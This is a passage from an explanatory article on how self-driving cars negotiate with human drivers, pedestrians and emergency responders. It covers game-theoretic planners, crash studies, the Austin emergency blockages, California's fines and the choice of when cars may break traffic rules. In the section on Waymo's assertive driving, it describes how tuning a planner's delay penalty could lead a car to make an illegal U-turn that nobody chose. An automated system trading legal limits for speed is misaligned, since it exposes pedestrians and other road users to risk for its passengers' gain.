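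Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the planner knew exactly where each driver would go if left alone. The actual space between cars is 15.5 m, but a merging car that wants 10 m of clear road in front and behind needs 24.5 m, including its own length. It can merge only if another driver makes room. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that everyone gives way a little.

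Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues took this further in 2016 with a planner that counted on its own effect on other drivers. A planner of the older kind chooses the plan u that gives the highest score R(u, h), where h is a fixed forecast of the human driver's actions. Theirs chose the plan with the highest

R(u, h(u))

where h(u) is what the human would do in response to u. To estimate h, they inferred what human drivers prefer from examples of their driving, and assumed that the driver would respond in the way that best satisfied those preferences. In a driving simulator, the resulting car would merge in front of a human-driven car, expecting it to slow down. At a junction where the researchers wanted the human to go first, the planner discovered that it could reverse slightly, which encouraged the other driver to proceed. Nobody had programmed that gesture.

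As the bus example shows, a car that relies on other drivers to brake is in danger when they don't. It may also become too aggressive if other drivers always give way.

Drivers also differ in how willing they are to make room. In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses as an angle φ how much a person cares about someone else's outcome:

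value to the driver = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

The angle φ describes how a driver weighs their own interests against another person's. At 0 degrees the driver is purely selfish, and at 45 degrees the driver gives both people equal weight. Suppose an oncoming driver could let you turn left, and yielding would delay them by three seconds but save you eight. The driver yields if 8 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 21 degrees. A car can estimate the angle that best explains a driver's behaviour, then use it to predict what the driver will do next. On recorded motorway driving and in simulation, adding this estimate cut the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. This doesn't establish that a car using the estimate would merge more safely among real people.

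Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*, object to judging people's characters this way, because a driver's behaviour depends heavily on how urgent the trip is. The example above supports their objection. If the oncoming driver is late for work and those three seconds feel like ten, the threshold rises from 21 to 51 degrees, and a fairly generous person looks selfish. This hardly affects predictions of the next few seconds, since the driver won't yield in either case, but it matters more if the car treats the driver as selfish for the rest of the encounter. They propose judging the self-driving car instead, by how often it enters space where someone else has the right of way. In a simulator, their planner increased its smallest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and its average speed by 2.5%.

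### Who leads and who follows

Sadigh's planner models driving as a Stackelberg game, in which the self-driving car moves first and the human responds. In Schwarting's model, drivers choose at the same time, each making the best choice given what the others are doing, which is a Nash equilibrium. For a long time, researchers mostly chose one of these structures in advance, then used driving data to tune it.

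Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, checked whether real drivers act at the same time or one after the other. They extracted 11,879 encounters from six large collections of recorded driving and found the moment when each vehicle's speed began to depart from what the road alone would explain. They called the changes concurrent if the two moments were within 0.4 seconds of each other. Depending on the collection and the type of encounter, 34% to 59% were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential, with one driver clearly moving first. In at least 80% of the sequential encounters, the order was stable, without the drivers repeatedly swapping the lead.

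So a planner that always assumes it is leading, or always assumes that both sides move together, will often be wrong. But we can't tell from the measurements what drivers were thinking. About 64% of the responses that Li and colleagues detected began within 0.4 seconds of the other driver's change, which is faster than most people can react to another car. Many of these drivers were probably anticipating each other, or responding to something else they could both see. The study also measured only speed, so it would have missed a driver who drifted over to claim a lane, or waved.

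Newer prediction software tries to infer the roles from the scene. M2I, a 2022 model, labels one vehicle in each potentially conflicting pair as the influencer and the other as the reactor. It predicts the influencer's path first, then the reactor's path given the influencer's. Other work treats the roles as uncertain and updates them during a merge. Learned planners can also pick up turn-taking without anyone modelling it as a game. The planner that learned to drive in Singapore by practising against copies of itself had to get past those copies to reach its goal.

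Robotaxi companies publish much less about how their own cars take turns. Waymo's August 2025 software release changed how its cars predicted other people's intentions, which is known mainly because the change led them to drive past school buses. By late 2025 its cars were driving more assertively, but a passenger can't tell whether a bolder merge came from better prediction or from a lower threshold for going. Academic researchers keep proposing planners that account for other drivers' reactions, but they usually test them without real people, according to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025). Simulated drivers react the way their programmers expect, so these tests can't show whether real drivers would react the same way.

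### What passengers filmed

Brown's larger video study, with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examined real people's responses in YouTube videos that enthusiasts had made while trying out Waymo and Tesla cars. As the University of Copenhagen describes, the researchers picked out sequences and studied them closely, concentrating on when road users yield and when they drive on. They did not code every minute of the footage.

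Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a clip in which a self-driving car had the right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first. The other drivers had slowed down to let it through, but it didn't respond in time, so they went. The family who waved a driverless car on had the same problem in reverse, because the car stopped for so long that they reasonably concluded it was waiting for them.

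Here, studying a few seconds closely is more useful than counting. A log of the five-car clip might record only a long wait and no broken rule. The video shows that the car missed at least one safe chance to go, so an engineer can see that it needs to recognise an offer and respond before the offer expires.

Like Brown's 2017 clips, these can't establish how common such failures are, and 18 hours of footage is far less than a fleet drives in a day. They show both Waymo's cars and supervised Teslas, so the failures don't all come from one system. The researchers didn't study a matching set of human drivers, who also miss offers and set off at the same time as someone else. The paper is from 2023, so it describes software that the companies have since replaced.

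### What the recordings from all-way stops show

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the human comparison that Brown's study lacks. They used recordings published by Waymo and by Lyft, which once ran its own self-driving programme, and searched the maps for junctions with a stop sign on every approach. They found about 2,600 occasions when two vehicles' paths crossed or merged there, most involving two human drivers.

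They measured the gap, meaning the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths meet and the second arriving. They also measured how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before that point, given its speed v and distance d:

required braking = v² / (2d)

They took the highest value during each approach. These are the averages for crossing paths.

| Went first, then second | Waymo: gap | Waymo: braking | Lyft: gap | Lyft: braking |
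|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 4.1 s | 0.53 m/s² | 4.7 s | 0.61 m/s² |
| Human, automated car | 5.3 s | 0.39 m/s² | 7.4 s | 0.65 m/s² |
| Automated car, human | 3.8 s | 0.69 m/s² | 3.9 s | 0.88 m/s² |

When the automated cars went second, they left longer gaps than people did. Lyft's gaps were especially long, at 7.4 seconds against 4.7 for people. Waymo's cars needed less braking than a human in the same position. Lyft's needed slightly more, which Rahmani and colleagues take as a sign that human drivers were pushing them into yielding.

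The bottom row is harder to interpret because the averages fit two explanations. Human drivers who went second had to brake harder after an automated car than after another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the automated car would go, and so slowed down late. But they also say that the measure reflects how aggressive the first vehicle was, because a driver who pulls out in front of you forces you to brake. The automated cars may therefore have been taking their turn rather firmly. The braking is also mild. A car 18 m away at 5 m/s (11 mph) needs to brake at 0.69 m/s² to stop, less than a tenth of the deceleration in a hard stop.

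The case counts are also evidence against the idea that automated cars always sit and wait. The automated car went first in 284 of 474 encounters with human drivers (60%) in Waymo's recordings, and in 213 of 496 (43%) in Lyft's. We can't say how often it should have gone first without knowing who arrived first. The researchers also left out encounters with a gap of ten seconds or more, which would have removed some of the worst hesitations. Still, a fleet with the 2009 problem would not go first 60% of the time. These recordings are several years old, and the two companies' results differ enough that we shouldn't talk about "automated cars" as if they all drove alike.

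### When drivers expect something else

People may also drive differently once they realise that another car is automated. Rahmani and colleagues review several experiments on this. In one in the Netherlands, some drivers merged abruptly in front of a car that appeared to be driving itself. Another found that people followed automated cars more closely only if they trusted the technology. Other researchers doubt the studies based on recorded driving, partly because an automated car's own sensors collected the data, and partly because drivers differ so much from one another.

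In *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) analysed reports of 555 crashes up to 2023 involving automated cars from Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. They turned each written account into a sequence of events and grouped similar sequences. They did the same for 39,270 crashes between human drivers in western US cities.

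Of the automated cars' 76 crashes during right and left turns, more than four in five were rear-end collisions, while human drivers' crashes in turns were usually between vehicles coming from different directions. In the most common type of right-turn crash, the automated car began to turn, stopped to yield, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In one account, a Waymo car set off when its light turned green, then stopped for oncoming traffic, and the car behind bumped it at about 5 mph. In another, a Waymo car was waiting for cross traffic before turning right on red when a car hit it at about 3 mph.

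In both accounts the automated car was obeying the law. The drivers behind were presumably looking past it at a gap they would have taken themselves, and expected it to go. Google had seen this pattern years earlier, when, according to Groden, human drivers rear-ended its cars in 12 of their first 16 minor accidents.

Not every rear-end collision is evidence of hesitation, though. In another group of crashes in the same study, both vehicles had usually stopped, often at a red light, before the human driver behind rolled forward into the automated car. A car standing at a red light has done nothing unexpected. Rear-end crashes are also common among human drivers, and the companies, which write the accounts of these crashes themselves, rarely state what the driver behind was looking at.

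Human drivers sometimes fail to yield when expected to. In 21 of the 555 crashes, an automated car was going straight when another vehicle ran a stop sign or red light and hit it. In one, an Audi rolled through a stop sign and struck the rear of an automated Lexus that had already begun to brake. Andriola and colleagues attribute 2.2% of the automated cars' crashes to such violations, compared with 1.2% of human drivers' crashes, although 21 out of 555 is 3.8%. They conclude that automated cars need to get better at anticipating people who run lights.

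That may be true, but the percentages don't establish it. If automated cars cause fewer crashes, those that other people cause will make up a larger share of the total, even if the cars avoid them as well as a human would. The finding that 68.5% of the automated cars' crashes happened at intersections, against 34.9% for human drivers, doesn't establish it either. Robotaxis drive mostly on city streets, which have many intersections, and California makes companies report even minor damage, while the human figures come from police reports that miss many small crashes.

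The share of crashes that happened in turns fell in the later years of the data, which Andriola and colleagues think may reflect software that behaves more as other drivers expect. Over the same period, a growing share involved hitting objects or scraping past oncoming vehicles in narrow streets, and they suggest the cars may have become more aggressive. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a fall in one kind of crash raises the share of all the others.

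## Pedestrians, police officers and emergency scenes

Pedestrians often wait at the kerb even where the law gives them priority, partly because a collision with a car usually hurts only them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball argued that self-driving cars would remove that reason to wait. He analysed crossing the road as a game of chicken, like the one between drivers at a stop sign but with far more at stake for the pedestrian.

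Suppose that getting across first is worth 10 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth nothing, and being hit costs 1,000. If q is the chance that the driver won't yield, then

value of stepping out = 10(1 − q) − 1000q

Stepping out is the better choice only when q, the probability that the car won't stop, is below 10/1010, or about 1%. Human drivers look at their phones, drink and lose their tempers, so a pedestrian can rarely be 99% sure that a stranger will stop. If everyone knows that a car stops for anybody in its path, q is close to zero, so stepping out is always the better choice and the car has to wait every time.

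The cost to the car can rise very suddenly. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, one every m seconds on average, and none of them ever waits. If the car needs T seconds with nobody stepping out, then

average wait = m(e^(T/m) − 1) − T

If the car needs a six-second gap (T) between pedestrians, an average of one pedestrian every ten seconds delays it by about 2 seconds. One every three seconds delays it by 13 seconds, and one every second by more than six minutes. Human drivers get through busy crossings partly because some pedestrians hold back.

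Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes Millard-Ball thought possible. City centres might become places where people walk and cars barely move. Governments might respond with fences and fines for crossing illegally. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait.

Pedestrians can rely on self-driving cars to yield only if they know which cars drive themselves, as The Drive notes. Suppose human drivers fail to yield 20% of the time and robotaxis always yield. If pedestrians can't tell them apart, robotaxis must make up more than 95% of the traffic before the risk that a car won't yield falls below 1%. But Waymo's cars are easy to recognise from the sensors on their roofs. The car also needs room to stop. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard travels about 13 m before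 it stops, so stepping out any closer is dangerous whatever the software does.

### Do people take advantage of robotaxis?

Some people deliberately trap self-driving cars by blocking their way. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a robotaxi and asked its passenger for her number. In a later case, a man blocked and hit a Waymo with three people inside. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and said they had no way to override it. The car drove off when the man moved far enough away. Wang's (2025) *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* reports that a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District cheered in September 2025 as men climbed on a Waymo, and that three of the cars were stuck at one point.

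These attackers relied on the car's refusal to drive at them, as Millard-Ball's model would predict. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed away, though many have been trapped by crowds too. But none of these people was trying to cross the road, so the incidents are weak evidence about everyday crossings. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* opens with an imagined everyday crossing, in which a man walks against the signal in front of a Waymo in Phoenix.

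There is also evidence that robotaxis don't always yield. In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, reported that Waymo cars often drove past him at a marked crosswalk on his way to work. He recorded more than a dozen doing so in a week, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, he says a car stopped about three times in ten. He says sticking one foot out worked only sometimes, but darting into the street made the cars stop. Waymo admitted no violation but saw an "opportunity for continued improvement".

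Fowler tested only one crosswalk and did not count how often human drivers stopped there, though he accepts that they often fail to. Still, his experience complicates Millard-Ball's model. The cars stopped for people in their path but often not for people asking to cross, which rewards darting out over waiting politely. A year later The Wall Street Journal described Waymo's cars as "getting impatient with pedestrians", so the company may be moving further from the car in Millard-Ball's model.

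There is no count of how often people step out in front of robotaxis compared with human drivers at the same crossings, so the everyday version of the argument remains a plausible prediction.

### Playing chicken with a real car

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) of the University of Lincoln tried a different answer to the problem, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person and doesn't always yield. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, its software repeatedly chooses between full speed and half speed. The chance of slowing rises as the two get closer but never reaches 100%, so the pedestrian can't be sure the vehicle will yield.

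Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle went no faster than 0.2 m/s, the participants had to take tiny steps, and a passenger held down a switch that stopped the vehicle when released. In 57% of the moments when the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, so this figure doesn't measure bullying by pedestrians.

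The passenger had to use the safety switch three times in 540 crossings. Each time, the participant admitted to testing the operator on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without the safety stop. Three is a small number, but these cases are direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they know a vehicle will stop.

Soni and Fox also estimated how strongly people wanted to avoid a conflict. The participants behaved as if a conflict were about as bad as a three-second delay, when a real collision should be as bad as a delay of millions of seconds. The vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s and could hardly hurt anyone, so they were probably avoiding an uncomfortable moment. Soni and Fox think a car that comes close enough to make people uncomfortable might get them to yield without putting them in danger. Creeping forward at a stop sign works in a similar way. On a 25 mph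 street, though, a car programmed to yield only most of the time would sometimes break the law at a crosswalk, and its makers would have to defend that choice after an injury.

Braking early helps pedestrians as well as drivers waiting to turn. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that early braking made people start crossing sooner, and that the car might then not need to come to a full stop. People in a virtual street can't be hurt, so these studies are better evidence of what people understand than of the risks they would take.

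### Reading a wave

Pedestrians rarely signal to drivers. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, cite a finding that explicit communication occurs in only 2.7% of crossings. Because gestures are so rare, software that detects them could produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose it recognises 90% of real gestures and wrongly reports one in 5% of crossings without any. In 1,000 crossings, it would detect about 24 of the 27 real gestures and report about 49 that never happened, so about two-thirds of its reports would be wrong.

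After recognising a gesture, a driver must work out whom it is meant for and what it permits. A raised palm may be meant for the car in the next lane, and one gesture that Bossen and colleagues recorded tells the nearest driver to stop and other drivers to pass. A "go" wave may allow a driver to go through a red light, or only to pull forward a few metres. The driver must also judge whether the person has authority, because a police officer can overrule a traffic light but a bystander can only advise on whether the road is clear.

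Bossen and colleagues tested three small video-interpreting AI models on eight short clips of an actor making traffic gestures in an empty room. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a model misses gestures or reports the wrong ones. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39. Human drivers scored 0.70, so people also misread gestures when they see only a short clip without a street around it. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and larger ones from 2026 would probably do better. The test is weak evidence about robotaxis, whose makers train on their own recordings.

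There is little public training data on police gestures. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public collection, which has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people acting out eight Chinese police signals. Bossen and colleagues list another, but it contains only body positions, not video.

Waymo began teaching its cars to read cyclists' hand signals in 2016. Digital Trends describes a 2019 demonstration in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction where the traffic lights were out. The car had already detected that the lights were out, so it had only the officer to follow. An officer who waves traffic through a working red light is harder to follow, because the car has to disobey the light.

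Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told council members that his department had noticed automated cars having trouble with human traffic control since July 2023, and that the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". One of Waymo's recalls of 30 November 2026 concerned cars that moved off when police were signalling them to stay stopped. Making cars quicker to obey a wave could make that mistake more common.

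### Austin, 1 March 2026

At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, emergency services in Austin received the first call about a shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. The Austin Chronicle reports that about eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Its account is based on what police, fire and ambulance officials told city council committees on 29 April.

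Waymo said the car was making a U-turn because the road ahead was blocked. According to CBS News, an officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove the car away. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts the blockage at about a minute, but FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* says it took an officer about two minutes to move the car. Robert Luckritz, the city's ambulance chief, said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds of the call and that he didn't believe the car affected any patient's outcome.

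A second blockage got less publicity but is more revealing. Firefighters had cleared a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars south while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted remote assistance.

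White's explanation doesn't quite fit this case. If the cars had followed the traffic light instead of the officers, they should have left on the next green. Something else was probably holding them, and officials haven't said what. The responders may have been part of the problem, since an officer who stands in the road to wave a car forward is also a pedestrian in its path. The rule to stop for people can then conflict with the rule to obey officers, much as Waymo's two school-bus rules conflicted.

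Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, so none of the cars should have been there. Ambulance commander Roger Patterson said the area Waymo closed to its cars was much smaller, and council member Paige Ellis said the closure took about half an hour to put in place after dispatchers asked for it. Waymo says it closed an initial area as soon as it heard from the city, then enlarged it as the scale of the emergency became clear. Both accounts could be true if the first closure was small and the larger one came late. Either way, part of the failure was how slowly people got a message to the company, which better gesture reading wouldn't have fixed.

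### Other emergency scenes

In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. In August 2025 an automated car stopped near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that body-camera video shows a deputy constable driving an empty Waymo out of the way of crews after a fatal gas explosion in Dallas.

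The evidence is weaker for an incident in San Francisco in November 2026. A video shows a Waymo on the I-280 freeway coming very close to a highway patrol car that was trying to slow the traffic, then turning on its indicator and appearing to try to pass the patrol cars. The highway patrol had not commented when *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described the video, so there was no official account of what the officers were doing or how fast anyone was going. If they were holding back traffic, they were signalling by the way they drove, and a car that treats a patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle would try to overtake it.

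NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter on 8 July that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It listed cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter does not include the number of incidents.

### What California will fine

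California has set time limits for companies whose cars get in the way. Some took effect in July 2026, and the rest come from a law the governor signed on 30 September 2026, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

| What the company must do | Limit | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a first responder's call | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Tell its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after the official message | 1 July 2026 |
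| Send a technician when an official asks | Immediately, or a fine of up to $5,000 | 1 July 2028 |
| Stop obstructing emergency or police operations | 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician, or a fine of up to $10,000 per car | 1 July 2028 |

California's two-minute rule gives the company two minutes to tell its cars to detour or leave. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes this as a deadline for the cars themselves, but they may take longer to get out. Such a rule could still have mattered in Austin if dispatchers' requests really took half an hour to take full effect.

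The $10,000 fine is less strict than it sounds. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) summarises it as a penalty for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes, but the 30 minutes start only when an official requests a technician. If an officer first spends ten minutes waving at the car and talking to remote assistance, the car can block the scene for 40 minutes before the company risks a fine. A city or county also has to sue, and the court then weighs how serious the obstruction was and whether it had happened before.

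The larger fine would not have applied to either Austin blockage, because neither lasted long enough. The law is better suited to a car that stays stuck until somebody moves it, like the one at the grass fire. The requirement to send technicians gives companies some reason to act quickly on shorter blockages, but a technician is unlikely to arrive within two minutes. Only better software, or closing the area sooner, would prevent a car from blocking an ambulance.

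Other governments are tightening their rules. In Texas, where state law stops cities from regulating self-driving cars, new state rules require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A bill in Congress would set national standards, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported in July.

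### How do human drivers compare?

Human drivers block ambulances too. NHTSA notes in its letter that they can face fines and even jail for it, but doesn't say how often it happens. Waymo says its cars handle encounters with emergency vehicles smoothly at all hours, but it doesn't give a rate either. Austin has logged 248 reports about automated cars since 2023, but these include crashes, near misses and stalled cars, and officials haven't independently verified them. The city has no matching list for human drivers.

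Officials complained about the Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe and not about other drivers there, which allows a rough comparison between the two. But people waved on by a firefighter usually go, and nobody records those who hesitate. When human drivers do get in the way, an officer can shout at them through the window. Several cars running the same software may also stop for the same reason, which could be why the Waymos ended up in a line.

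A fair comparison would require counting how many robotaxis and how many human drivers came upon each emergency, how many of each got in the way, and for how long. Cameras on ambulances and fire engines could record much of this. From July 2028 California will require companies that operate automated cars to record obstructions and response times, and the state will publish summaries every quarter. The law requires no such count for human drivers.

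## Deciding when a car may break a rule

When an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, the car can let it through by pulling forward over the stop line, which in many places still counts as running the light. A human driver decides in a second or two and is solely responsible for the decision. In a robotaxi, engineers made that decision months earlier, and it applies to every car in the fleet.

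Getting a car to break a rule takes little engineering. Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car crossed the lane boundary once they turned an absolute limit into a penalty. It is much harder to decide which rules a car may break, for what reasons, and whether its makers or the legislature should make those choices.

### Four reasons for breaking a rule

People who argue about whether self-driving cars should break traffic laws often have different situations in mind.

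| Reason | Example | Who gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | Swerving over a solid line to miss a child | The child | Oncoming traffic |
| Getting past an obstruction | Going round a parked delivery van | The passengers and everyone queuing behind | Oncoming traffic |
| Matching the flow of traffic | Doing 75 mph in a 65 zone because everyone else is | The passengers, and drivers who would otherwise have to overtake | Anyone in a crash at the higher speed |
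| Saving time | Rolling through a stop sign on a quiet street | The passengers | A cyclist or pedestrian the car has missed |

Hardly anyone objects to a car that crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a child. Breaking a rule to save time is the hardest to defend, because the passengers gain a few seconds while people outside the car bear the risk.

A car can break the same rule for different reasons. One doing 75 mph in a 65 zone may be keeping pace with traffic or speeding to arrive sooner. If it slows to 65 on the same road at 3 a.m., when nobody else is around, it was keeping pace with traffic.

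### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of Full Self-Driving that could roll through stop signs on purpose. Tesla described the feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to switch it on in the settings, and it worked only at all-way stops where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 mph already, have a good enough view, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a full stop.

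The speed threshold is 2.5 m/s, about as fast as a slow jog. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard can stop from that speed in 1.6 m. But rolling through saves very little time, about 2.3 seconds compared with a full stop that includes a one-second pause at the line. Slowing from 2.5 m/s to zero and speeding up again, both at 2 m/s², takes 2.5 seconds and covers 3.1 m, which a car rolling at a steady 2.5 m/s covers in 1.25 seconds.

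Tesla's conditions are much like those of careful drivers. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, told The Wall Street Journal that she does rolling stops, but "only if it's safe". However, a driver who has failed to notice a cyclist also thinks it is safe, and the software could check only for the people it had detected. A full stop gives the driver or the software more time to spot someone, and gives that person more time to react to the car.

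NHTSA met Tesla about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issues and that the cars had slowed to about 2 mph, although the recall report gave a maximum of 5.6 mph.

The lack of crashes is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If something has not happened in n attempts, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Tesla didn't state how many rolling stops its cars had made, but suppose it was a million. The true rate could then be as high as one crash in 333,000 rolling stops. At that rate, someone who passes ten stop signs a day would have such a crash about once in 90 years. The average human driver has a crash of any kind about once in 40 years, based on one crash per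 540,000 miles and a typical 13,500 miles a year. So a million rolling stops without a crash could not rule out a large increase in risk.

Tesla's engineers had at least written down the conditions for a rolling stop, so regulators could read them and object. Within ten days of the first meeting, the company had agreed to remove the feature. But in February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars for several faults, including a risk of entering a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely. The company has since replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a trained network, which has no rolling-stop setting to switch off.

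### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to wait a long time behind obstructions. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in them since May 2024, told The Wall Street Journal that one had waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She stopped taking Waymos downtown, but by late 2025 she was using them there again and found that they went round other cars, sometimes passing closer than a human driver would.

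Waymo made this change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, the product director who used the double yellow line as an example, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that timid cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. The change serves both the public and Waymo's business.

Other people described behaviour that is harder to justify. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Another started accelerating as soon as Marc Schreiber, who was using a crosswalk, had cleared its front. Drossler said a friend had seen one roll through a stop sign. In San Bruno, a Waymo made a prohibited U-turn in front of two police officers on patrol, who were talking about how Waymos had begun to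 drive more like people.

It's unclear how much of this Waymo intended. Ludwick said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, but wouldn't discuss particular incidents. The company says its cars are designed to come to a full stop, and Drossler's account is second-hand. After the U-turn, a Waymo employee apologised to the officers through the car's speaker and promised to look into it, which makes the turn sound more like a mistake than a policy. The only violation Waymo has confirmed as a design choice is crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped vehicle, and some states allow that.

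A company can also cause violations that nobody chose. Suppose a planner adds up penalties, with 100 points for an illegal U-turn and one point for each second of delay. If the U-turn would save 90 seconds, the car obeys the sign. If engineers raise the delay penalty to 1.2 points a second because passengers complain about overly cautious driving, the delay adds 108 points and the car makes the turn. Waymo hasn't published its planner, so this may not be what happened in San Bruno. But it shows why engineers who raise the penalty for delay need to recheck every rule that the car weighs against it.

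Jeffries, who was in the back seat, liked the change, while Schreiber, who was on foot, preferred the old version. Two people are too few to show that passengers and pedestrians generally disagree, but a company that tunes its cars by passenger ratings will get little feedback from pedestrians.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred the company's robotaxis from all California freeways from 11 November 2026. The DMV cited three Waymos that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that had been involved in the incident with Highway Patrol cars on I-280. Paoletto describes the officers there as conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars deliberately slow the vehicles behind them. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents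 involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed its performance.

There is no proof that assertive driving caused either incident. The cars in the construction zone probably failed to recognise a closure. On I-280, though, assertiveness may have made a mistake worse, since a less assertive car might have stayed behind the patrol cars even if it did not recognise what they were doing.

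### Should people adapt to the cars?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who was then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, argued in 2018 that the cars should not have to cope with everything people might do. Asked about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, he said he thought many systems could handle one at a crosswalk. But he said companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate instead of building AI for a pogo stick on a highway. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, objected that the industry was changing its promise. It had said that self-driving cars would eliminate traffic deaths, and now this seemed to depend on everyone else learning to behave differently.

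Ng's argument is strongest when the cars would otherwise have to copy a bad habit. If human drivers kept to the speed limit, a self-driving car would have no reason to exceed it to match the flow. His argument also helps a little with obstructions, because illegal parking causes many of them, but cars also break down and trees fall. Brooks has the better case on avoiding crashes. Small children, drunk people and drivers having a stroke will not respond to a request to be considerate, and cars will still have to swerve for them. The dispute matters little when a car would break a rule to save time, because other people's behaviour doesn't force it to roll through a stop sign on an empty street.

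The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids considered the same question in a 2018 paper on the ethics of mixed traffic, in which people and machines share the road. They asked whether automated cars should drive more like people or people more like automated cars, and argued that researchers had neglected the second option. They had in mind technology as well as persuasion, such as cars that limit the speed at which people can drive them.

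Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that warns the driver about exceeding the speed limit or helps to hold the car to it, although the driver can override it. If most cars had such a system and drivers left it on, traffic would slow towards the limit. Speed limiters restrict human drivers, but they would save lives even on a road with no self-driving cars, so the case for them doesn't depend on their convenience for companies that sell self-driving cars.

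Changing how people drive takes decades because old cars stay on the road and customs persist after laws change, but a robotaxi company has to decide now how fast its cars should go. Nyholm and Smids also discussed a third approach, in which a person and a machine share the decisions. Remote assistance is based on this approach, and Germany has written a version of it into law.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

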